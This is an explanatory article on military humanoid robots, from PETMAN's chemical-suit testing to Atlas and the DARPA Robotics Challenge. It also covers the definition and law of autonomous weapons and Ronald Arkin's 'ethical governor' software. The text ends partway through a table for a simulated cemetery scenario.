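# Military humanoid robots from PETMAN to 2026, and the ethics of machines that decide to kill

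## What makes a robot an autonomous weapon, and what the law asks of whoever fires

A humanoid robot has a body shaped like a human's, with two legs, two arms and a torso. Military agencies have paid for several since the late 2000s. The best known is PETMAN, a walking humanoid that the American company Boston Dynamics built to test chemical protection suits for the US military, and that became a public image of the robot soldier. An autonomous weapon is a weapon of any shape that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules.

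Critics of autonomous weapons make two main objections. Some argue that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, as the law of war requires of anyone who attacks. Others argue that a machine without a conscience should not decide to kill, even if it could make that distinction perfectly. Both objections concern the decision to attack, so they apply whether or not the machine is humanoid.

The popular name "killer robots" may bring to mind a robot soldier, as the Turkish outlet Anews remarked in November 2026, but a weapon's autonomy depends on what it does. The name merges three separate questions: what shape a machine has, whether it carries a weapon, and who or what decides to fire.

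### Shape, arms and the decision to fire

PETMAN was humanoid but unarmed, so the question of who decides to fire never arose. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons, does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous.

Suppose an army mounts a gun on a tracked vehicle, and a soldier steers the vehicle and fires the gun over a radio link. This is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot's movements from a distance in real time. The soldier decides on every shot, and would still do so if the robot had legs and arms instead of tracks. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, wrote that all the armed robots then in use had a person in control of lethal force.

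A drone that locks on to a target is harder to classify. The pilot watches the video, marks a particular truck and approves the attack; the drone's software then tracks the truck and steers into it. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, takes the same view. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that neither locking on to a target that a person has already defined nor navigating to it makes a weapon autonomous by itself.

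The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is an autonomous weapon that looks nothing like a soldier. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. As Sharkey describes it, the Harpy detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and, if the radar is not a friendly one, dives into it. No person approves the attack on that particular radar.

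A drone that locks on to a target a person chose can look exactly like one that selects its own target, both from the ground and on film. This is one reason accounts of current practice differ. KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) described the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued four days earlier with two other campaign groups, cited growing reports that armed forces were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. Both could be right about different weapons. Anews noted that public information does not always establish how far a person took part in a given attack.

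An autonomous weapon need not be advanced, or even able to move. The ICRC counts the landmine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon because a person lays it and the victim later sets it off by stepping on it. The American directive excludes mines from its scope. A humanoid robot with a rifle would be an autonomous weapon if its software fired at any human outline, but not if a soldier were at the controls.

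### What it means to select a target

For years, most of the international debate used a definition that the US Department of Defense published in 2012. There was no agreed international definition, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Under the US definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 directive drops the word "human", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it still defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

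The ICRC's definition is similar and adds the mechanism. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radio emission. Software or a simple trigger compares the measurement with a "target profile", which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) describes as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it has therefore chosen a description, and probably does not know which object or person will fit it, or exactly when and where.

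But people choose target descriptions for ordinary weapons too, so much depends on what "select" means. Under the American directive, a commander who orders an attack on all tanks of a certain model in a certain valley has not selected a target. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, because it is a specific target group. A model of tank is only a class, and a weapon that finds members of that class on its own is autonomous.

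Governments drew a similar distinction in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The CCW is the main forum for the subject. On 4 September 2026, the chair of its expert group read out the understanding behind the group's text, which is recorded in an automatic UN transcript. Under that understanding, a group of targets counts as specific if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined it themselves, for example by identifying a formation. A category within which the system determines what to attack does not count as specific, and a weapon that works this way still falls within the text's characterization of an autonomous weapon.

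The chair also said that the text depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording about the purpose of its design. The American directive, by contrast, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This class includes "fire and forget" missiles whose seekers find the target after launch, provided that the crew follows procedures that make it likely only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. Tests based on capability and intention could well classify the same missile differently.

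States have also argued about the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the term used in the UN talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the delegations that insisted on keeping it. The word may exclude little in practice, because the characterization in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW expert group, still covers a system that can be used without loss of life, for instance to destroy equipment.

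### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe how much control a person has by where that person is relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it, and striking.

With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each use of force. The teleoperated gun and the drone that locks on after approval both meet this condition, though the drone relies far more on software. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene between activation and strike, perhaps because the weapon has no communication link or acts too fast.

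A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon. The American directive expressly classes it as one, under the term "operator-supervised". According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time, and mines are the main exception. Typical supervised weapons are close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and active protection systems, which do a similar job for armoured vehicles. Armed forces mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and other plainly military objects, in places without civilians. Many of the weapons are stationary.

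A supervisor's ability to intervene depends on time and attention. Someone watching a ship's gun engage a missile has only seconds to act. A person in the loop can also approve whatever the system proposes, a habit known as automation bias, which the CCW draft calls on states to mitigate. Whether someone is in the loop or supervising therefore does not determine how much judgement they exercise.

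The official texts do not require any one of these arrangements either. American policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is compatible with all three. The CCW draft refers to context-appropriate human judgement and control, and lists ways to exercise it before the weapon is released: limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks. At the September session, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase. Austria and many campaigners want much more than this, but even the ICRC does not ask for a person to approve each shot against, say, an incoming missile.

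### The rules for attacks

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict and consists chiefly of the Geneva Conventions, their protocols and customary law. It imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and the CCW draft adds "not on machines". The ICRC likewise holds that the person who decides to launch a weapon must answer for the lawfulness of the attack, whatever the weapon does after activation.

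Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977. Turkey and the United States, among others, have not joined it, though the ICRC regards the central rules as customary law that binds every state.

**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians (Articles 48, 51 and 52). An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because circumstances change, an object can stop being a lawful target while looking exactly the same. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. In case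 of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian (Article 50(1)) and that an object normally in civilian use is a civilian object (Article 52(3)). Article 51(4) also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective.

Civilians lose their protection from attack if they take a direct part in hostilities, but only for as long as they do so (Article 51(3), and Article 13(3) of Additional Protocol II for civil wars). Whether they are taking a direct part can depend on their motive. In an example from the ICRC's position paper, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking a direct part, and soldiers may attack him while he does so, but nobody may attack him on that basis if he steals them for personal gain.

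Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone, including combatants, who is **hors de combat**, or out of the fight. A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions protects him in civil wars. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The law prescribes no single way to surrender, and countries disagree even about the white flag. Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

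**Proportionality** prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)). The attacker must weigh the two before the attack, based on what he can reasonably foresee, and must include indirect harm. The treaty gives no formula for weighing them.

Article 57 requires **precautions** from those who plan or decide on an attack. Planners and decision-makers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give civilians effective warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

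A soldier with a rifle can make all these judgements just before firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon must make them before activating it, because by definition no further human decision follows. The ICRC regards each engagement by the weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates it. On this reading, the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, over the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" begins. Whichever view is right, a soldier who is a lawful target when the weapon is activated may be wounded, and therefore protected, by the time it finds him. This timing problem would remain even for a robot that recognized people well, although Sharkey and others argued that robots could not apply distinction at all.

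### Three meanings of "conscience"

The objection about conscience needs some sorting too, because people in this debate use the word in three ways.

Conscience can mean a moral feeling that stops a person from acting. A soldier may have an enemy in his sights and the legal right to shoot, but be unable to do it out of pity or disgust. This kind of conscience can spare people whom the law allows him to kill. It is also unreliable, because fear and anger affect the same soldier.

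"Conscience" can also mean the capacity to judge that an act is wrong and to refrain for that reason, even without emotion. Sharkey's paper draws on a distinction between functional morality, which assumes that a robot has enough agency and cognition to make moral decisions, and operational morality, which concerns the ethical use of robots by the people who commission and deploy them. He imagines a care home owner who turns down the heating to save money, until the authorities make him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The residents are warm again, but it would be odd to call the thermostat ethical. Sharkey uses the comparison to criticize the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed software that would block a robot's unlawful attacks and whose work Sharkey describes as an attempt at an artificial conscience. Such software might hold fire in exactly the cases where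 a conscientious soldier would, but not because killing would be wrong. Defenders of the software can reply that this difference matters little to the person who survives.

Critics who say a machine has no conscience generally mean both that it cannot feel the moral weight of an act and that it cannot judge the act wrong and refuse it.

The phrase "public conscience" in the treaties comes from the Martens clause, which places people whom no specific treaty rule covers under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The CCW draft repeats it. Evidence about the public conscience has to come from what people and governments think and declare, because it is not a faculty of soldiers or machines. A weapon could therefore pass every technical test and still offend it. An ordinary artillery shell might not offend it, even though the shell has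 no inner life.

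## PETMAN and Atlas, 2007 to 2015

PETMAN stands for Protection Ensemble Test Mannequin. A protection ensemble is the suit, hood, mask, gloves and boots that a soldier wears against chemical weapons. The US military needs to test whether the whole outfit keeps out nerve agents and vesicants (agents that blister the skin), but it cannot expose people to them.

### Why the military wanted a robot in the suit

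Before ordering a robot, the Defense Department commissioned a feasibility study, the National Research Council's *Soldier Protective Clothing and Equipment* (2008). The council was part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The study's committee met four times between January and May 2007.

According to the National Research Council, testers at the time had two partial methods. They exposed fabrics and separate items, such as filters, masks and gloves, to real chemical agents. They also ran the Man-in-Simulant Test, in which people in full gear exercised in a chamber containing a simulant, a safer chemical that behaves much like the agent. Neither method showed how well a complete outfit on a moving body resisted a real agent.

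The Army had already tried to fill this gap with a machine. In 1992 it was preparing a $3.4 million robotic mannequin called Manny at Dugway Proving Ground, its chemical test site in Utah, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Manny’ Ready to Suit Up for Chemical Testing* (1992). Manny could walk, breathe and sweat, and it kept its skin at 37°C. Sensors in its rubber covering could detect a billionth of an ounce of agent. But Manny could not stand by itself, so a steel arm held it up at the small of the back.

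British and Canadian researchers had the same problem. Britain's Porton Man, named after the Porton Down defence laboratory, had joints at the shoulders, elbows, hips and knees. A motor and pulleys moved its hands and feet in a marching motion, usually at 30 cycles a minute. The Canadian mannequin weighed 24 to 27 kg, had a carbon-fibre shell and could also run, squat and walk in a crouch. Both hung on support structures. The council noted that these limited the mannequins' movement and affected the fit of protective equipment. Neither mannequin sampled chemicals in real time or simulated human physiology.

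The Defense Department therefore wanted a mannequin that moved like a soldier, ideally with nothing holding it up. It had to match the 50th percentile of male body measurements in the military's handbook, so that masks and suits would fit and seal properly. It had to walk and march at 4.8 km/h, squat, kneel, lie down, get up again and crawl in two different ways. Its materials had to survive nerve and blister agents, and testers had to be able to decontaminate it between trials. For many other features the department set both a minimum and a more ambitious goal:

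| Feature | Minimum | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Tether for power, data and physical support | Free-standing, with power and fluids inside the body |
| Sweating | 0.4 litres an hour | 0.11 to 1.8 litres an hour, depending on exertion |
| Breathing | 50 litres a minute | 10 to 115 litres a minute, depending on exertion |
| Operation before servicing | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Chamber temperature | 32°C | −32°C to 52°C |
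| Wind in the chamber | Up to 16 km/h | Up to 259 km/h |
| Leak measurement | Existing sampling methods | Readings every second |
| Jumping jacks | Stepping sideways, one foot at a time | Full jumps |

The National Academies committee concluded that existing technology, or modest improvements to it, could meet most of the minimum requirements individually. It also thought a tethered robot could meet the minimum. Meeting all the requirements together was not possible at the time.

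The committee said the main design challenge was fitting the motors, power, computers, chemical sensors, and equipment for breathing and sweating into a body the size of an average man's. Without a tether, the robot would run on batteries for about two hours. Longer tests would need less movement, some way of recharging or refuelling, or a tether.

The committee suggested a cheaper approach to pursue alongside the robot. A person could wear a body suit fitted with real-time sensors under the protective gear during the existing simulant test. The wearer would move, breathe and sweat naturally, so engineers would not have to reproduce these functions in a machine, and the approach would take "a small fraction" of the money and time the robot required. But the wearer could not be exposed to real agents.

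The need to test with real agents was debatable. The committee wrote that simulants reproduce almost all the physical features of real agents, whereas a robot that reproduces human movement and physiology is difficult and expensive to build. When committee members asked why the military needed real agents, defence officials replied that they had to recreate an authentic battlefield environment, which would be important for demonstrating the tests to soldiers. This reason has as much to do with soldiers' confidence in their suits as with chemistry. The committee did not rule on it because the department was reviewing its priorities separately.

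### Why PETMAN had to aim a rifle

Some of PETMAN's requirements do sound like the specification for a robot soldier. It had to hold and aim four weapons as the Army's rifle manual describes: the M4, the M16A2, the M24 sniper rifle and the experimental XM8. The department's specification, reprinted as the National Academies' *Description of the PETMAN System Feasibility Study*, required the robot to aim while standing, kneeling on one knee and lying prone, and to make the movement of pulling a trigger. In one of the two crawls, it had to drag its rifle by the sling with the muzzle off the ground.

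These movements mattered because they strain the suit. Jennifer Hughes, a manager at an Army chemical defence laboratory, asked whether gaps or weak points open up in the outfit when a soldier runs or kneels to shoot (Martin, 2025, *Lab Gets Nod to Build, Operate Motion Manikin for Chemical Testing*). She was speaking of a later test mannequin, but her question applies equally to PETMAN. A raised arm can pull a sleeve away from a glove, and a cheek pressed to a rifle stock can shift a mask. A test on someone standing still with their arms at their sides might miss both leaks.

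The department wanted a machine that would repeat a programmed series of exercises and record its body position every second. The specification does not mention finding a target, deciding whether to shoot or hitting anything, so such a machine would not have been an autonomous weapon even with a loaded rifle.

It is also unclear whether the finished robot could handle a rifle as specified. Dittmar, in *Firefighting Technology*, lists powered joints down to the wrists but none in the fingers. The exercises she describes include squatting, kneeling, walking and slow jumping jacks, all without a weapon.

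### How the finished robot worked

Boston Dynamics based PETMAN on BigDog, its four-legged robot for carrying loads over rough ground. Army Technology reported that PETMAN used a similar mechanical design and walking algorithm. The company unveiled a prototype in October 2009. The following spring, Edwards (2010) wrote that it still looked like "a box on legs", though Robert Playter, the company's vice-president of engineering, promised that the final version would have the size and shape of a standard human. The prototype reached about 7 km/h and could keep its balance when shoved.

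The company's engineers described the design in *PETMAN* (Nelson, Saunders and colleagues, 2012), an article in a Japanese robotics journal. Dittmar later summarized the article for firefighters. The robot had 29 joints powered by hydraulic cylinders and hydraulic rotary actuators. Each leg and each arm had six joints, and the back and neck had five between them.

PETMAN walked dynamically, as people do, with its body off balance for part of each step until the next footfall caught it. A robot that walks statically keeps its weight over its feet and can stop safely at any point in a step, but PETMAN had to measure and correct its movement continually. Inertial sensors measured the tilt and acceleration of its body, and sensors in the joints measured position and force. An onboard computer read the sensors and controlled the joints.

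A human operator communicated with the robot from outside the chamber. The developers' software let testers write a sequence of movements in advance, such as standing, squatting, turning while squatting, stepping sideways with arms raised and then walking. The robot balanced automatically as it carried out the sequence. It did not need to navigate, because it walked in place on a treadmill and a turntable set its direction relative to the wind.

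PETMAN's covering had to act like skin under the suit being tested while protecting the machinery from the chemical agent. Hard shells joined by flexible sleeves formed an airtight seal around the robot. The covering controlled its surface temperature and released sweat, so that conditions under the suit resembled those around a working soldier. Chemical sensors embedded in the skin recorded whether, when and where agent got through the suit. The location was especially useful because a leak at the wrist points to the join with the glove, while a leak in the middle of the back points to the fabric.

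PETMAN was less independent than some descriptions suggested. It balanced by itself, and Dittmar wrote that it needed no mechanical support, but it wore a loose safety harness with three cables. If the robot fell or broke down, the harness caught it and helped it start again without anyone entering the poisoned chamber. According to a later feature in Army Technology, a tether supplied the robot with continuous power.

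The developers ran two-hour endurance tests and reached a walking speed of 4.8 km/h, which matched the department's original minimum. The endurance tests, at least as Dittmar reports them, were far shorter than the 12 hours of operation the department had also listed.

### Delivery and later fate

The Midwest Research Institute, a Kansas City research organization that later became MRIGlobal, won the contract for the whole test system. Reliable Plant's *MRI to create robotic mannequin system for Army* gave the contract's value as $26.3 million and listed Boston Dynamics as the subcontractor that would design and build the robot. Other companies worked on the simulated physiology, the sealed chamber and the installation. Articles that give $26.3 million as the price of PETMAN therefore overstate the cost of the robot alone.

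The partners originally expected to finish in April 2011. In December 2013, MRIGlobal (2013) announced that the five-year programme, which began with an award in November 2008, had ended and that the system was now at Dugway. The announcement described the tests in the future tense. MRIGlobal's undated web page, *Photo of Individual Protective Equipment Mannequin System (IPMES)*, credits the Dugway system with providing real-time data on leaks.

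Army accounts from 2025 suggest that the Army did not use PETMAN regularly. Zierow (2025) wrote in *Porton Man Robotic Test System* that the only robotic facility for testing whole outfits against real agents had until then been in Britain. At Dugway, testers were still exposing masks, gloves, boots and suits to the agents separately. The Army had just signed a $1.7 million contract for a version of Porton Man, and Zierow expected it to be the first system of its kind in the United States. He did not mention PETMAN, although Dugway had received it more than a decade earlier.

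Hughes gave a similar account at the Army's laboratory in Maryland, which was developing a second American mannequin from the British design. She told Martin that her colleagues had to use simulants and volunteers before that mannequin. PETMAN may never have passed validation, or the Army may have used it for a while and then retired it. The published accounts don't show which, but they make it unlikely that PETMAN became the standard test its sponsors had planned.

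Porton Man had meanwhile improved considerably since the council described a pulley-driven machine in 2008. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *MoD unveils protective suit test robot* reported on a £1.1 million version with more than 100 sensors that could walk, march, run, sit, kneel and raise its arms to sight a weapon. It covered many of the movements the Americans had wanted, and its makers did not have to solve free-standing balance. The price of the American copy is not fairly comparable with PETMAN's $26.3 million, however, because Dugway already had a suitable steel chamber that needed only minor upgrades.

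### Who paid for PETMAN, and how it became a robot soldier

The Pentagon's chemical and biological defense offices funded PETMAN, although it is often described as a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for speculative military research. Dittmar names the Chemical and Biological Defense Program as the sponsor, as did Boston Dynamics in a project description published by Big Think. Defense Daily reported that one phase of the contract came from the Joint Program Executive Office for Chemical and Biological Defense, which had also initiated the feasibility study.

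Other sources credit the Army. The Washington Times reported in January 2009 that the Army had awarded the $26.3 million contract, and the National Research Council's *Making the Soldier Decisive on Future Battlefields* (2013) referred to development "with Army support". The money could still have come from the chemical defence programme, since Army officials helped run the effort and the robot was going to an Army site.

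The claim that DARPA funded PETMAN is harder to defend. Army Technology's profile of PETMAN first names the Chemical and Biological Defense Program as the funder, then states that DARPA awarded the $26.3 million contract in April 2009. The Washington Times had reported an Army award of the same sum three months earlier. When Boston Dynamics showed the robot walking in protective clothing, Nanowerk ran the headline *DARPA reveals their most human-like robot yet (w/video)* above an article that correctly explained the chemical tests. The mistake was easy to make because DARPA had funded BigDog and, by 2013, was also paying Boston Dynamics for Atlas, a humanoid that looked much like PETMAN.

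The videos did as much as the funding error to make PETMAN look like a weapon. Footage from October 2011 showed a headless machine that walked with a human gait, did press-ups and recovered when someone pushed it. In the April 2013 video, it had a head and wore a gas mask and camouflage suit. Viewers could see a soldier's outline but not the leak sensors under the clothes, and popular coverage often compared the robot to the Terminator.

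Some of the coverage was calmer. Robohub's *Video of Boston Dynamics’ PETMAN in action* (2013) reported that the Defense Department had funded the robot to test protective clothing, and explained why it had to sweat. Army Technology's writer found the earlier, headless prototypes spooky, but compared the new robot's arm-waving to David Brent's dancing. Brent is the hapless manager in the television comedy *The Office*.

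Atlas also became linked to the idea of a robot soldier. In an article about DARPA's later robotics competition, the trade magazine Soldier Modernisation called portable power the greatest challenge so far in developing "a truly autonomous robotic soldier". The competition was about disaster response, and none of its tasks involved a weapon, but a robot that can cross rubble, open doors and use tools designed for people would also have military uses.

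### Atlas

DARPA funded Atlas, which derived from PETMAN. Dittmar wrote that Boston Dynamics was building on PETMAN's software and mechanical advances to create a robot for rough terrain. Army Technology reported that Marc Raibert, the company's president, had already spoken of using PETMAN in situations like the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2022, Boston Dynamics pledged not to arm its general-purpose robots.

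PETMAN exercised on a treadmill in a known room, so its developers could script its movements. In its new job, Atlas had to handle ground and objects that nobody had measured beforehand, so Boston Dynamics gave it a sensor head with a laser range finder and stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two views. Atlas had 28 hydraulically powered joints and hands that could use human tools, and it could climb using both its hands and feet. The 2013 model still drew its electricity through a tether.

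The human shape also had a different purpose in each robot. PETMAN needed a human body to wear a soldier's clothes. Atlas had arms and legs so it could use the stairs, doors and valves that buildings have for people. Other shapes might do that work as well or better, and DARPA let teams in its competition try them.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA launched the Robotics Challenge in 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, in which radiation kept workers out of places they needed to reach. The agency wanted robots that could work in a damaged site while people directed them from a safe distance. In the first contest, in June 2013, teams controlled a simulated Atlas. DARPA then lent real Atlas robots to several of the best teams, while other teams built their own robots.

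Sixteen teams took part in the trials in Florida in December 2013. They had 30 minutes for each of eight tasks, which included driving a vehicle, climbing a ladder, clearing debris, cutting through a wall and closing valves. Safety lines protected many of the robots from falls. The Japanese company SCHAFT won with its own robot, scoring 27 of a possible 32 points. The best team with an Atlas, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), scored 20.

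DARPA made the finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015 much harder. Each of the 23 teams had one hour to complete eight tasks in a single run, with one point for each:

- drive a vehicle to the site
- get out of it
- open a door and go through
- turn a valve
- cut a hole in a wall with a power tool
- complete a surprise task, which changed from one day to the next
- cross rubble or clear a way through debris
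- climb a short flight of stairs

The robots now had to work without safety lines or external power, so Boston Dynamics had rebuilt Atlas to run on a battery. A team lost ten minutes if people had to go in and help its robot. Each team could make one run per day, and its better run counted, with time as the tiebreaker.

Human operators were in charge throughout, but they sat out of sight of the course and knew only what the robot's sensors showed them. DARPA also restricted their connection to imitate a disaster site with damaged communications. Once a robot was indoors, a slow link of 9,600 bits a second stayed open, but the fast link for images cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time. Operators could not reliably steer every joint with a joystick under these conditions.

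Most teams therefore divided the work between people and software. An operator might mark the valve's position on a three-dimensional image from the robot and choose a grip. Software would then calculate the arm movement, and the operator could check the plan before the robot carried it out. For walking, people approved or adjusted the planned footsteps, and the robot's controller kept it upright as it took them. The division varied by team and task. The robots did more for themselves than under pure teleoperation, but people still identified most of the important objects and decided what to do next.

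Three teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST, a South Korean university, won the $2 million first prize with its DRC-Hubo robot in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC came second with its Atlas in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue team came third with CHIMP in 55 minutes and 15 seconds. Of the three robots, only the Atlas relied entirely on walking. DRC-Hubo could kneel and roll on wheels, and CHIMP had tracks on its limbs.

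Those designs avoided much of the risk of falling, which was the most visible problem of the finals. Robots fell on the rubble, at the door and while getting out of the vehicle. An Atlas from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology damaged an arm when it fell getting out on the first day. CHIMP also fell, but got up without physical help. Most of the robots could not recover from small slips as humans do, by grabbing a rail or taking a quick extra step.

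One Atlas team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, scored seven points without a fall or any physical help from people. Its leaders included Christopher Atkeson, who had served on the National Research Council committee that assessed PETMAN in 2007. The team worked cautiously and used 56 minutes of the hour.

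## The attempt to program a conscience, 2006 to 2012

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In 2006 he began designing software to make this possible. He called its central part an ethical governor, which blocks lethal action unless coded legal and mission constraints permit it.

The US Army Research Office paid for the work. Arkin received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of an American computing society. He spent the first year surveying military people, roboticists and policy makers about lethal robots, the second designing the system, and the third building and testing a prototype. The magazine said it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

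### Why Arkin expected robots to behave better

Arkin told the New York Times in 2008 that his research hypothesis was that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than humans currently can, though he never claimed they would be perfect. He made the case at length in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

His main reason was that a robot does not need to protect its own life. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. Commanders can have a robot hold fire until it is more certain, even if they sometimes lose the machine. Arkin also pointed out that a robot would not shoot out of fear, anger or a wish to avenge a friend. Nor, he argued, would it suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to interpret new information as confirming what they already expect.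 He thought robots would eventually have better sensors than human eyes and combine information faster than people, and that a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report their crimes.

Some of these advantages do not require an autonomous weapon. An unarmed robot with a camera can report crimes, and the operator of a teleoperated robot can also wait without being in danger. Only the arguments about anger, stress and speed support taking the decision away from a person.

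### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's evidence about soldiers came largely from the Army Surgeon General's Office, whose Mental Health Advisory Team questioned troops in Iraq in 2006. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. It was the fourth such assessment since the war began and the first to cover battlefield ethics.

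The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that about 10% of those surveyed admitted abusing noncombatants or damaging their property. Fewer than half would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant as those who screened negative.

Arkin also cited the survey's findings on attitudes. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

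In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, one official drew a more comforting conclusion, crediting leadership and training with keeping troops who had such thoughts from acting on them. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the tenth of respondents who admitted abuse or damage.

The survey supports Arkin's view that stress and anger make soldiers behave worse. But it relied on self-reports, and the misconduct it covered was mostly needless violence and property damage, whereas Arkin's software was designed to govern decisions to fire. The survey also could not show how often a robot would make mistakes in the same situations. Sharkey similarly argued that soldiers' misconduct does not mean a machine would do better.

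Sharkey wanted the money spent on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and on better training, monitoring and accountability. The military responded to the survey with training. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, included strategies for improving battlefield ethics instruction. MDedge's *Iraqi Civilians Hit Hard by Suicide Bombs* described a Lancet study, led by Christopher Warner, of an Army programme that used film clips to teach an infantry brigade about dilemmas involving noncombatants. Afterwards, troops said they treated noncombatants better and were more willing to report misconduct. These were again self-reports, but they suggest that soldiers can improve on the record Arkin wanted robots to beat.

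### How the governor works

Arkin named his ethical governor after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine running within set limits. The software sits between the program that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. If it blocks a lethal action, the robot continues its mission without firing.

The process starts when the robot's control program proposes an attack. The recognition system labels each possible target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, and gives a number for how certain the label is. People set the minimum certainty before the mission. If the certainty is below that minimum, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better look.

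The governor combines this information with maps and mission orders to produce simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital". It compares these statements with prohibitions and obligations that people have written. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may use weapons. The rules of engagement are also the source of the obligations, which specify what the robot must attack.

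Lethal action requires that no prohibition applies and that at least one obligation does. Let *D* mean that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, *F*₁ to *F*ₙ that particular prohibitions apply, and *O*₁ to *O*ₘ that particular obligations apply. The condition is then:

*D* and not *F*₁ and … and not *F*ₙ and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₘ)

A single prohibition outweighs any number of obligations. The governor also lets the robot fire only when an obligation requires it. This requirement is stricter than the law, which allows a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant without an order to do so.

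If the proposed attack meets this condition, the governor estimates collateral damage. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It then checks the expected harm against a table of military necessity with five levels, and blocks the attack if no combination is acceptable. The prototype allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration.

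### The cemetery

Arkin's team tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery is inside a "kill zone", an area where the mission allows attacks. The control program proposes an attack because the team had set it, for the demonstration, to attack any identified enemy.

The governor's answer depended on these inputs:

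| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| The group consists of enemy soldiers | The simulated recognition system, which the team assumed was accurate |
| The group is in a kill zone | Software, using boundaries that people drew |
| The cemetery is a cultural landmark | People |
| The group is near the landmark | Software, using a map and a coded meaning of "near" |
| The robot must not attack near cultural landmarks | People, who turned their reading of the laws of war into code |
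| Military necessity is level 2 | People |

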